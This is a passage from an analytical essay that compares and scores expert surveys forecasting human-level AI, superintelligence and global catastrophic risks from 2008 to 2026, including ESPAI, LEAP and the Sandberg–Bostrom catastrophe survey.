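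If the mathematics milestone fell in autumn 2026, the five-year rule implies human-level machine intelligence by autumn 2031. That is 19 years before the poll's median 50% date and a year after the earliest one. If a human-level AI researcher arrives in 2027, which some forecasters consider likely, the rule implies 2032.

These dates deserve little weight as forecasts because each rule was one person's opinion and rested on an assumption about which abilities go together. The person who named mathematics presumably thought that a machine able to match the best mathematicians would need nearly every other human mental ability. But AI learned to prove theorems while it still made elementary mistakes in office work. The AI researcher is a better milestone because a machine that does AI research as well as people can help build its successor, and so could bring about what the milestone predicts,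 whatever else it is bad at.

### From human level to superintelligence

In their third question, Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The table gives the median answers. The last column shows what the 30-year figure would be if the yearly chance implied by the two-year answer stayed constant. For example, a 10% chance in two years is about 5% a year, which gives a 30-year chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

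| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | 30-year figure at a constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (theorists) | 10% | 60% | 79% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 91% |
| EETN (Greek AI association) | 5% | 55% | 54% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 54% |
| All, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% | 79% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 79% |
| ESPAI, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% | 79% |

In three of the four groups, the stated figure is within four points of the constant-chance one. The typical respondent seems to have thought superintelligence could come in any year after HLMI, with no year much more likely than another. Someone confident of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own designs faster and faster, would instead put most of the probability in the first few years. A minority probably did so, since the mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median.

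Combining these answers with the dates for HLMI gives a minimum forecast for superintelligence. A person who held all the median views would expect a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, which implies at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The TOP100 medians imply at least a 25% chance by 2080. The full probabilities would be somewhat higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2040 or 2050 and lead to superintelligence quickly.

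ESPAI's medians are similar, but its question differed in two ways. It covered the time from the stricter kind of HLMI, which should shorten the wait, to AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions rather than most, which should lengthen it. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out.

ESPAI also asked respondents to judge the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. That is compatible with a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years, since the acceleration could take more than two years to begin, and faster technological progress would take time to produce such machines.

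In 2025 METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress in effective compute, the extra computing power that old methods would have needed to match new models.

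The experts' median probability for the acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Eighteen participants are too few for precise conclusions, but their answers suggest that the disagreement about speed after human level is partly about what "human level" means for a researcher, because the experts saw a large difference between outdoing humans on month-long projects and replacing them altogether.

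### Why two steps may be the wrong picture

Both surveys assumed that machines would first reach human level and then surpass it. This assumption holds fairly well within a single field. The first chess programs that could compete in human tournaments appeared in the late 1960s, and Deep Blue beat the world champion about 30 years later. Language models made similar progress in mathematics much faster. ChatGPT often got school arithmetic wrong in late 2022, and four years later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

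Many people in the 2011 poll imagined AI progressing from the level of a mouse to a monkey to a human, or from a toddler to an adult. In that order, a machine passes the typical person before it passes the best one. The order does not hold across all professions, because AI systems have outdone the best mathematicians while robots still struggle with jobs that most adults can learn in a few weeks.

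The gap between HLMI and superintelligence therefore depends on a few professions in the middle. Suppose there are 100 professions and "most" means 51. When AI reaches a typical human's level in the 51st, it may already far surpass every human in 45 others. To meet the description of superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's question, it then has to far surpass every human in only six more. If those six are office jobs, the wait could be a few months. If they are trades such as plumbing, it could be decades, even if the AI's abilities in everything else are the same.

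This problem is worse in ESPAI's version. It counts HLMI as reached only when machines have mastered the last task, and by then they would probably have been far better than people at most others for years. Its question about the following two years mainly concerns the professions that are hardest to automate, so the answers are weak evidence of how fast AI improves in general.

Uneven progress could also mean that the fastest period comes before HLMI. The usual argument for an intelligence explosion only requires machines to be good at AI research, not at nursing or construction. If AI takes over its own development while people still do most manual work better, progress could speed up greatly before HLMI exists under either definition. The two-year period would start only when HLMI arrived, and by then superintelligence might be only months away.

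## Dates from later surveys of AI researchers and forecasters, 2016 to 2026

Müller and Bostrom suggested that someone repeat their questionnaire. Nobody has repeated it exactly, but the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes close. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times since 2016, with almost the same questions. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

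### Who answered ESPAI

Grace's team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals, whatever their interest in human-level AI.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from the two main machine learning conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, a random half of the total | 738 | 17% |
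| October 2023 | 18,459 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

These response rates are lower than the 31% in the 2012–13 survey, but the team did more to keep opinions from influencing who replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023 the team first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team then extended the offer to everyone.

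The team also used public data to compare 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, but most such traits had no clear connection with the dates people gave. One exception was that researchers with a first degree from Asia, who were somewhat less likely to reply, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods concludes that an unbiased sample would have given slightly earlier dates.

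The sample was broad, but few respondents had studied the question. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. They also seemed unaware of how much their field disagreed. In 2023, 44% thought their own view differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, although the answers ranged from a few years to never.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI, and about 250 gave dates for each of 39 individual tasks. In 2016, 259 people gave dates for HLMI, and as few as 24 did so for some tasks.

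### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance of HLMI in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points by adjusting the shape and scale of a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises toward 100%. They then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

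A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two points and miss the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, and the overall dates hardly changed.

Other choices mattered far more. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labor and took the median curve instead of the average, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073. He was very unsure whether the median was the better choice. He recommended that people stop quoting a single year. In his combined data, a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

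### The dates from 2016 to 2023

In 2016, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 on the averaged curve. In 2022 the two dates were 2029 and 2060, though AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first reported the 50% date as 2059. In 2023 they were 2027 and 2047.

In 2019, between the first two ESPAI surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers from the same two conferences. They changed the definition to machines that can do all or almost all of the tasks people can do, and got a 50% date of 2060. AI Impacts warns against comparing these results directly with ESPAI's because Zhang's team reworded many of the questions. Still, the 2060 date is no evidence that opinion shifted much between 2016 and 2022.

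The 50% date then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI researchers seem to have changed their minds, because changes in who was surveyed explain almost none of the shift. The 2023 survey drew on four additional conferences and journals, but the 50% date for HLMI among respondents from those venues was within about three months of the date from the original two conferences.

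Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' dates for single tasks moved much less than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which moved 13 years earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Part of the difference arises because some tasks were already close. A task eight years away in 2022 could not move 13 years closer. If its date moved from 2030 to 2029, the time remaining fell from eight years in 2022 to six in 2023, or by a quarter. The time remaining until HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, or by about a third.

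Only the 2016 survey's 10% date has passed so far. Machines could not do every task better and more cheaply than workers by the end of 2025, so this forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, the same as the 2012–13 respondents' 10% forecast for 2022.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it does not seem to have published them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one.

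Some online forecasters expected general AI sooner than the researchers did, and their dates moved earlier over time. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In 2023, a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety gave a date of 2043. These forecasters chose to work on the question, unlike most ESPAI respondents, and Metaculus has its own definition of general AI.

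### A panel that would vote on whether AGI exists

The most recent large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has two parts:

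- A commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

The forecasters estimated whether and when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

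Someone who held all the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%). On a straight line between those points, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050.

Settling the question by vote has the advantage of producing an answer. Müller and Bostrom never said who would decide whether HLMI existed, and people could argue about it for years after 2040. But a vote also makes panelists forecast each other's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the others will take five years to admit it should answer 2040. The vote could also come too early if a system impresses panelists but still fails in a few occupations they know little about. And someone has to keep the panel going, possibly until 2100.

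In the same survey, panelists predicted the longest METR time horizon that AI would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel expected for the year had already happened.

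The experts' median date for AI completing an eight-hour task was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability grew as fast as METR's figures for 50% reliability, it would have gone from three hours to eight in about five months. Both groups probably expected too little progress in software, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of their AGI dates, which depend on the office job AI takes longest to master.

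### How much later than 2040?

At first sight, every later survey of researchers or experts was less optimistic than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | All or almost all of the tasks people can do | 2060 |
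| ESPAI, 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | About 2057 (2050 if it happens before 2100) |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions rather than disagreement, because ESPAI's HLMI can't arrive before Müller and Bostrom's but could arrive much later. A consistent researcher who gave ESPAI's version a 50% chance by 2047 must have given Müller and Bostrom's at least that much. If the 2023 survey had used the older definition, its 50% date should have been 2047 or earlier, and a date seven years earlier would have closed the gap.

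Nobody has measured how many years the stricter definition adds, but the answers about single occupations offer some evidence. In 2016, among respondents who named years, the median time until a 50% chance of automation was 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople and 30 for surgeons, according to AI Impacts. The median for HLMI was 40 years. Respondents apparently expected machines to take over some very common jobs decades before they could do every task. That could account for the whole gap between the 2012–13 and 2016 results, though the occupation questions were also in a different part of the survey, which affects the answers.

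The closest comparison uses only respondents who named years, as everyone did in 2012–13, and takes the plain median of their answers.

| Survey | Years until a 10% chance | Until 50% | Until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, counted from 2013 | 9 | 27 | 62 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 |

In calendar years, the 2023 answers for 10%, 50% and 90% probability are 2028, 2043 and 2073, compared with 2022, 2040 and 2075 in 2012–13. The dates differ by only six, three and two years, even though the 2023 sample was much larger and more neutral and was questioned ten years later about a harder target. The stricter definition should have made the dates later, but progress since 2013 should have made them earlier, and the two effects may have roughly canceled out.

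LEAP's definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's about office work, because one lagging occupation is enough to delay AGI, but it leaves out physical work. A machine could meet LEAP's definition without being able to do most of the jobs people hold, so 2057 is not an upper limit for Müller and Bostrom's question. LEAP's experts may also have been more cautious about AI than the 2012–13 respondents, but the difference in wording makes this impossible to establish.

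### Which survey would do best if HLMI came in 2035, 2045 or 2060?

Once the year HLMI arrives is known, these forecasts can be compared by logarithmic score (lower is better), which is calculated from the probability each survey gave to that year. If probability is assumed to rise evenly between their 2022 and 2040 dates, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2035 a 2.2% chance, so their score would be −ln(0.0222), or 3.81, if HLMI arrived that year.

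The table does the same for the other surveys. For ESPAI 2023 it also uses the 20% and 80% points of the averaged curve, which Adamczewski gives as 2031 and 2110. The LEAP figures include the 20% chance that the panel never votes for AGI this century.

| Survey | HLMI in 2035 | HLMI in 2045 | HLMI in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all respondents | 2.2% (score 3.81) | 1.1% (4.47) | 1.1% (4.47) |
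| 2012–13, TOP100 | 1.5% (4.17) | 1.5% (4.17) | 2.0% (3.91) |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 1.1% (4.50) | 1.1% (4.50) | 1.1% (4.50) |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 1.3% (4.35) | 1.3% (4.35) | 1.3% (4.35) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1.9% (3.98) | 1.9% (3.98) | 0.5% (5.35) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 1.5% (4.17) | 1.8% (4.01) | 1.3% (4.32) |

If HLMI arrived in 2035, the oldest survey would score best, ahead of ESPAI 2023, even though its respondents had put about 19 percentage points of probability on the years up to 2026, which the LEAP panel knew had passed without HLMI. If it arrived in 2045, ESPAI 2023 would score best, with LEAP just behind. If it arrived in 2060, the most-cited authors surveyed in 2012–13 would score best, because they put a lot of probability on the 2050s and 2060s.

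The differences are small, however. For 2035, the best survey gave twice the probability of the worst, so even HLMI arriving that year would favor the best over the worst by only two to one. The order also depends on the straight lines drawn between the published points. If the chance of HLMI in each year, given that it hadn't arrived yet, were instead constant between those points, ESPAI 2023 would narrowly beat the 2012–13 survey for 2035 (2.1% to 2.0%), and the 2012–13 survey would come first for 2045, with 1.9%. The straight lines also exaggerate ESPAI 2023's poor result for 2060, because they spread the probability evenly over the 63 years from 2047 to 2110, which gives the earlier years too little.

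The table also assumes that machines would meet all the definitions in the same year, which is unlikely. If they matched typical workers in most professions in 2035 but didn't surpass people at every task until 2045, each survey would be scored against a different event. The 2012–13 respondents would score 3.81 for the first and the 2023 researchers 3.98 for the second, so both would have done well even though their 50% dates are seven years apart.

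### How well researchers dated single tasks

The predicted dates for single tasks can now be tested. In February 2023, Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks from the first ESPAI. The respondents' median answers implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. He said that some of these judgments were subjective and that the true number could be from seven to 15. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, reviewing the same forecasts after ChatGPT's release, called them "just right" overall.

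In a corrected version of his analysis, Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.26 if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

The experts were better at predicting how many tasks AI would be able to do than which ones would come first. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 tasks, but had no idea which ones, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to the experts, because he rounded their probabilities down. They did know something about the order, since randomly swapping their dates between tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games.

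This pattern has become much clearer since. Half of the 2016 respondents had estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, and those ten years ended in mid-2026. Their median answers add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks. Levermore had already counted ten in early 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that the total is probably well above 13. The table shows five tasks from the 2016 survey. The 50% dates come from the averaged curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

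| Task | 50% date | Median chance by mid-2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | 50% | Feasible by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 25% | Feasible by about the end of 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Feasible by 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 5% | Largely feasible in 2026 |
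| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | 55% | Apparently not yet |

The **Putnam competition** is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems so hard that the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best student had scored 90. DeepSeek's result came about 25 years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date, and their 5% forecast for mid-2026 gets a Brier score of 0.90. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier forecast, with at least an even chance within ten years, but it was still too late.

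Writing software from a specification also came early, though by a smaller margin. The task in the 2016 survey was to write readable code that sorts lists, given a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could do this kind of task in 2021, three years before the 50% date. The 2023 survey added a much harder task, building a website from scratch that takes payments securely, with no further human help. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance by 2028. METR's results from November 2026 suggest that this forecast was also slightly too late.

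The 2022 respondents answered a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from advanced AI, notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 accomplished within months some things that these researchers had expected to take years. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of 18 milestones from the 2016 survey. The method may explain some of this. The team kept all the old tasks on the list and used a gamma curve, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and so can't represent the view that AI can already do a task.

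The largest error was on famous open problems in mathematics. The 2023 respondents' 50% date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or a similar one, without further human input was 2047. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026, more than 20 years earlier. If the chance of success had been the same every year, that date would imply at most an 8% chance by the end of 2026 and a Brier score of about 0.84.

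In 2025, LEAP's experts answered an easier version of the question, which also counted substantial help from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. It happened in September 2026, which gives the forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but only because the question allowed 15 years. Spread evenly, 60 percentage points over 15 years is four a year, which implies only about a 5% chance of its happening by September 2026.

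Early success in mathematics doesn't mean that HLMI will also come decades earlier than researchers said. In 2016 their 50% date for publishable theorems was only two years before their date for HLMI, so they seem to have considered research mathematics one of the last things machines would learn. They expected folding laundry to be among the first, but AI still can't do it as fast as a shop employee. ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to master every task, so progress in mathematics does little to bring it closer if robots are late. Müller and Bostrom's version requires only most professions, so AI's unexpectedly fast progress at desk work would do more to bring it closer.

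## The 2008 estimates of disaster before 2100

The 2008 survey contains far fewer testable predictions than the surveys of AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely each of eight causes was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median answers. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a billion deaths, which shows roughly how likely extinction would be if that cause killed at least a billion people.

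| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
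| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | |

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom.

### The AI row

AI is the only cause with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. For every other cause, the median for extinction is at most half the median for a billion deaths. The typical respondent apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives no reasons, but one may be that most disasters limit themselves. Epidemics slow down as survivors become immune, and wars end when one side gives up. A hostile machine far more capable than people might not stop, and people might be unable to stop it.

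The match may be less exact than it looks, because people tend to give round numbers. Someone who thought 6% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction might have written 5% for both. Respondents also gave a 10% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, which leaves about 5% for one that kills at least a million but fewer than a billion.

The 5% estimate for extinction combines the chance that superintelligent AI exists before 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone, so respondents with very different views of its danger could give the same answer. One might have thought it 50% likely to exist and 10% likely to cause extinction if it did, while another might have put those chances at 10% and 50%. The estimate also excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their prospects, which would count as an existential catastrophe in the 2012–13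 survey.

Only molecular nanotechnology weapons had as high a median estimate for extinction as AI, and their estimates were higher at the two lower thresholds. Neither technology existed in 2008, yet together they account for 10 of the 17.6 percentage points in the sum of the eight extinction medians. A similar group would probably not rank the two equally today, because AI has since advanced greatly while molecular nanotechnology weapons remain hypothetical.

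Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology. Others recommended crash programs, so that the technology would end up in the right hands and could help against other disasters.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) argues that new technology is the greatest worry because humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with its own inventions. The survey's low estimate for natural pandemics, a 0.05% chance of extinction in the 91.5 years from July 2008 to the end of 2099, fits this argument. It amounts to one extinction in about 183,000 years. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so the estimate is, if anything, a little high, although air travel and large cities now help diseases spread.

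Bostrom also argues against trusting very small estimates, because the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong may be larger than the estimates themselves. If there is a 5% chance that the 0.05% figure rests on a mistake, and the true risk would then be 2%, the overall estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.15%, three times the original.

### Do the figures add up?

If the eight causes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997, or 83.6%. That leaves a 16.4% chance of extinction, less than the 19% respondents gave for all causes together.

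Dangers missing from the list could explain the difference. Respondents who added their own mentioned climate disasters, asteroids, physics experiments and threats nobody has thought of yet. Together, the missing dangers would need about a 3% chance of causing extinction to raise the total from 16.4% to 19%.

However, the rows overlap, so the 16.4% total includes some disasters twice. Every nuclear war is also a war, and an AI might kill people with an engineered virus. If a war could kill everyone only through nuclear or nanotechnology weapons, the "all wars" row adds nothing new. Leaving it out lowers the total to 13%, and the unlisted dangers would then need a 7% chance to make up the difference.

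The war figures are also hard to reconcile. Respondents gave a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons and 1% from nuclear war, but only 4% from all wars. These figures are consistent only if much of the nanotechnology risk comes from terrorists or other attackers outside a war. Respondents may have believed this, or they may not have compared their estimates.

Even when each person's estimates are consistent, the medians for separate dangers can fail to combine to the median total risk. Suppose three people consider three independent dangers, and each gives a 10% chance to two of them and zero to the third, each person choosing a different danger for the zero. Each person's total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But the median for every danger is 10%, and three dangers of 10% combine to 27%. If each person instead gave 15% to a different danger and zero to the others, all three medians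 would be zero, although everyone estimated a total risk of 15%.

The closeness of 16% and 19% is therefore only weak evidence that individuals answered consistently. A proper test would compare each person's overall figure with their eight answers.

### Pandemics and wars since 2008

Two of the table's 24 forecasts for single causes now have known outcomes. Since the survey, wars have killed at least a million people, and so has a natural pandemic, provided that COVID-19 was natural. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. Deaths from all causes exceeded the expected number by 22.1 million over the same years, according to *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization's annual compilation of health data.

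Scientists have not settled where the virus came from. A panel of 27 independent experts found that the evidence favored spread from bats to people, either directly or through another animal (WHO, 2025). The panel could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had withheld information. *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025) reports that the panel also rejected the idea that the virus arrived on imported frozen food, and found little support for deliberate manipulation in a laboratory.

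American officials are more inclined to blame a laboratory. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin, and some US intelligence agencies favor an accidental leak with low or moderate confidence. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided and mostly favor an animal source.

COVID-19 would clearly belong in the engineered row only if someone had altered the virus. If a researcher had accidentally caught an unmodified bat virus at work, the pandemic would have started in a laboratory with a natural virus, and the labels "natural" and "engineered" don't clearly cover that case.

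If the COVID-19 virus was natural, the 60% forecast for a natural pandemic gets a Brier score of 0.16. If it was engineered, the 30% forecast for an engineered pandemic gets 0.49, and the natural forecast could stay open until 2100. The origin matters less when scoring whether any pandemic would kill a million people. If the two risks are treated as independent, the forecasts imply a 72% chance of such a pandemic, which scores 0.08.

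The 60% estimate looks low compared with the historical rate. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more. At that rate of three per century, the chance of at least one between July 2008 and 2100 is 94%. Respondents may have expected vaccines and better monitoring to reduce the danger. They evidently weren't counting AIDS, which was already killing more than a million people a year.

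If COVID-19 was natural, its early date also favors the historical rate. If the risk is the same every year, a 60% chance by 2100 implies a 17% chance by the end of 2026, while the historical rate implies 43%, about 2.5 times as high.

The war forecast was easier to check. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in wars, in fighting between other armed groups and in attacks on civilians. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) uses these figures to report a total of 4.2 million deaths from 1989 to 2025, but gives no separate total for the years since 2008.

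Organized violence killed about 1.05 million people in just six of those years. Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg's *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements* reports almost 76,000 deaths in 2018, 20% fewer than in 2017 and 43% fewer than in 2014, which implies about 95,000 in 2017 and 133,000 in 2014. Poleg's *Deaths in Organized Violence* gives about 317,000 for 2022. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, gives 188,000 for 2024, and Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives 244,600 for 2025.

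Not everyone would call a massacre or a fight between drug cartels a war, but the conflicts in Syria and Ukraine killed about 790,000 people, nearly all of them since 2011, and the wars in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Gaza and Sudan easily make up the rest. The Uppsala data also leave out deaths from the hunger and disease that wars cause.

The 98% forecast took little skill, despite its nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. At the average rate since 1989, organized violence kills a million people about every nine years, and the forecast covered more than 91 years.

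These results count slightly against the suspicion that people at a conference on catastrophes exaggerate every danger. Both events happened, and the pandemic estimate now looks too low. But wars and pandemics have a long record to consult, and a person who judges them well can still be far off about superintelligent AI.

COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of the world's population, and a pandemic would have had to be 45 times as deadly to kill a billion people. Even for pandemics and wars, events since 2008 provide little evidence about whether the extinction estimates were reasonable.

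### Eighteen years without an AI catastrophe

Superintelligent AI doesn't exist yet, so it has killed nobody since 2008. This is almost no evidence for or against the 5% estimate. If the risk were the same every year, a 5% chance over 91.5 years would imply a chance of 1 − 0.95^(18.5/91.5), or about 1%, in the 18.5 years to the end of 2026.

A respondent who gave extinction from AI a 5% chance before 2100 should therefore have been 99% sure that it would not happen by now, while someone who considered it impossible would have been 100% sure. Our survival so far is only 1.01 times as likely on the second view as on the first, so a reader who found the two equally credible in 2008 should now favor the second by 50.3% to 49.7%. On the same assumption, the 5% estimate falls to 4% because fewer years remain.

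The other disasters that haven't happened add little evidence about the estimates' accuracy. If COVID-19 was not engineered, none of these six causes has reached a million deaths: AI, nanotechnology weapons, nanotechnology accidents, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. If the causes are independent and their yearly risks constant, respondents' medians implied a 77% chance that all six would stay below a million until the end of 2026. A forecast that gave all six no chance of reaching a million therefore fits the record only 1.3 times as well as the respondents' medians.

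A constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for AI in particular, because nearly all the risk from superintelligent AI comes after it exists. Suppose a respondent gave it a 5% chance of existing by the end of 2026 and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did. They would have put the chance of extinction by now at no more than 0.5%, so they would learn even less from our survival than if the yearly risk were constant.

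Progress in AI is more relevant to the estimate than the lack of a catastrophe. A respondent who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of existing before 2100, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it did, would have answered 5%. If recent progress has raised the first figure to 90%, the answer becomes 9%, even if the respondent thinks the machines are no more dangerous than before. Better methods for controlling AI could lower the second figure and cancel out the increase.

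If an extinction forecast came true, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors always see a past without extinction, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. Bostrom notes that this problem, which he and others call an "anthropic shadow", weakens the argument that natural dangers must be small because humanity has survived them for so long. The problem is much smaller for the million-death column, since most people would survive such a disaster and could count the dead.

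### Later uses of the 19% figure

The survey's results made up the Future of Humanity Institute's first research report, according to the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page. Bostrom used the 19% in his 2012 paper, where he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the issue. He added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

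A footnote to that sentence cites the survey's 19%, with the caveat that the respondents' views were "not necessarily representative of the wider expert community". It also cites the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or 9.5% per century.

The two numbers almost exactly span Bostrom's range, but only the survey figure was meant as an estimate. Stern's team used theirs to calculate how much weight to give people in the future. Both numbers cover only extinction, so the total for existential risk, a broader category, should be higher.

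Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still carried the survey's table in October 2021, along with a warning about the survey's limitations.

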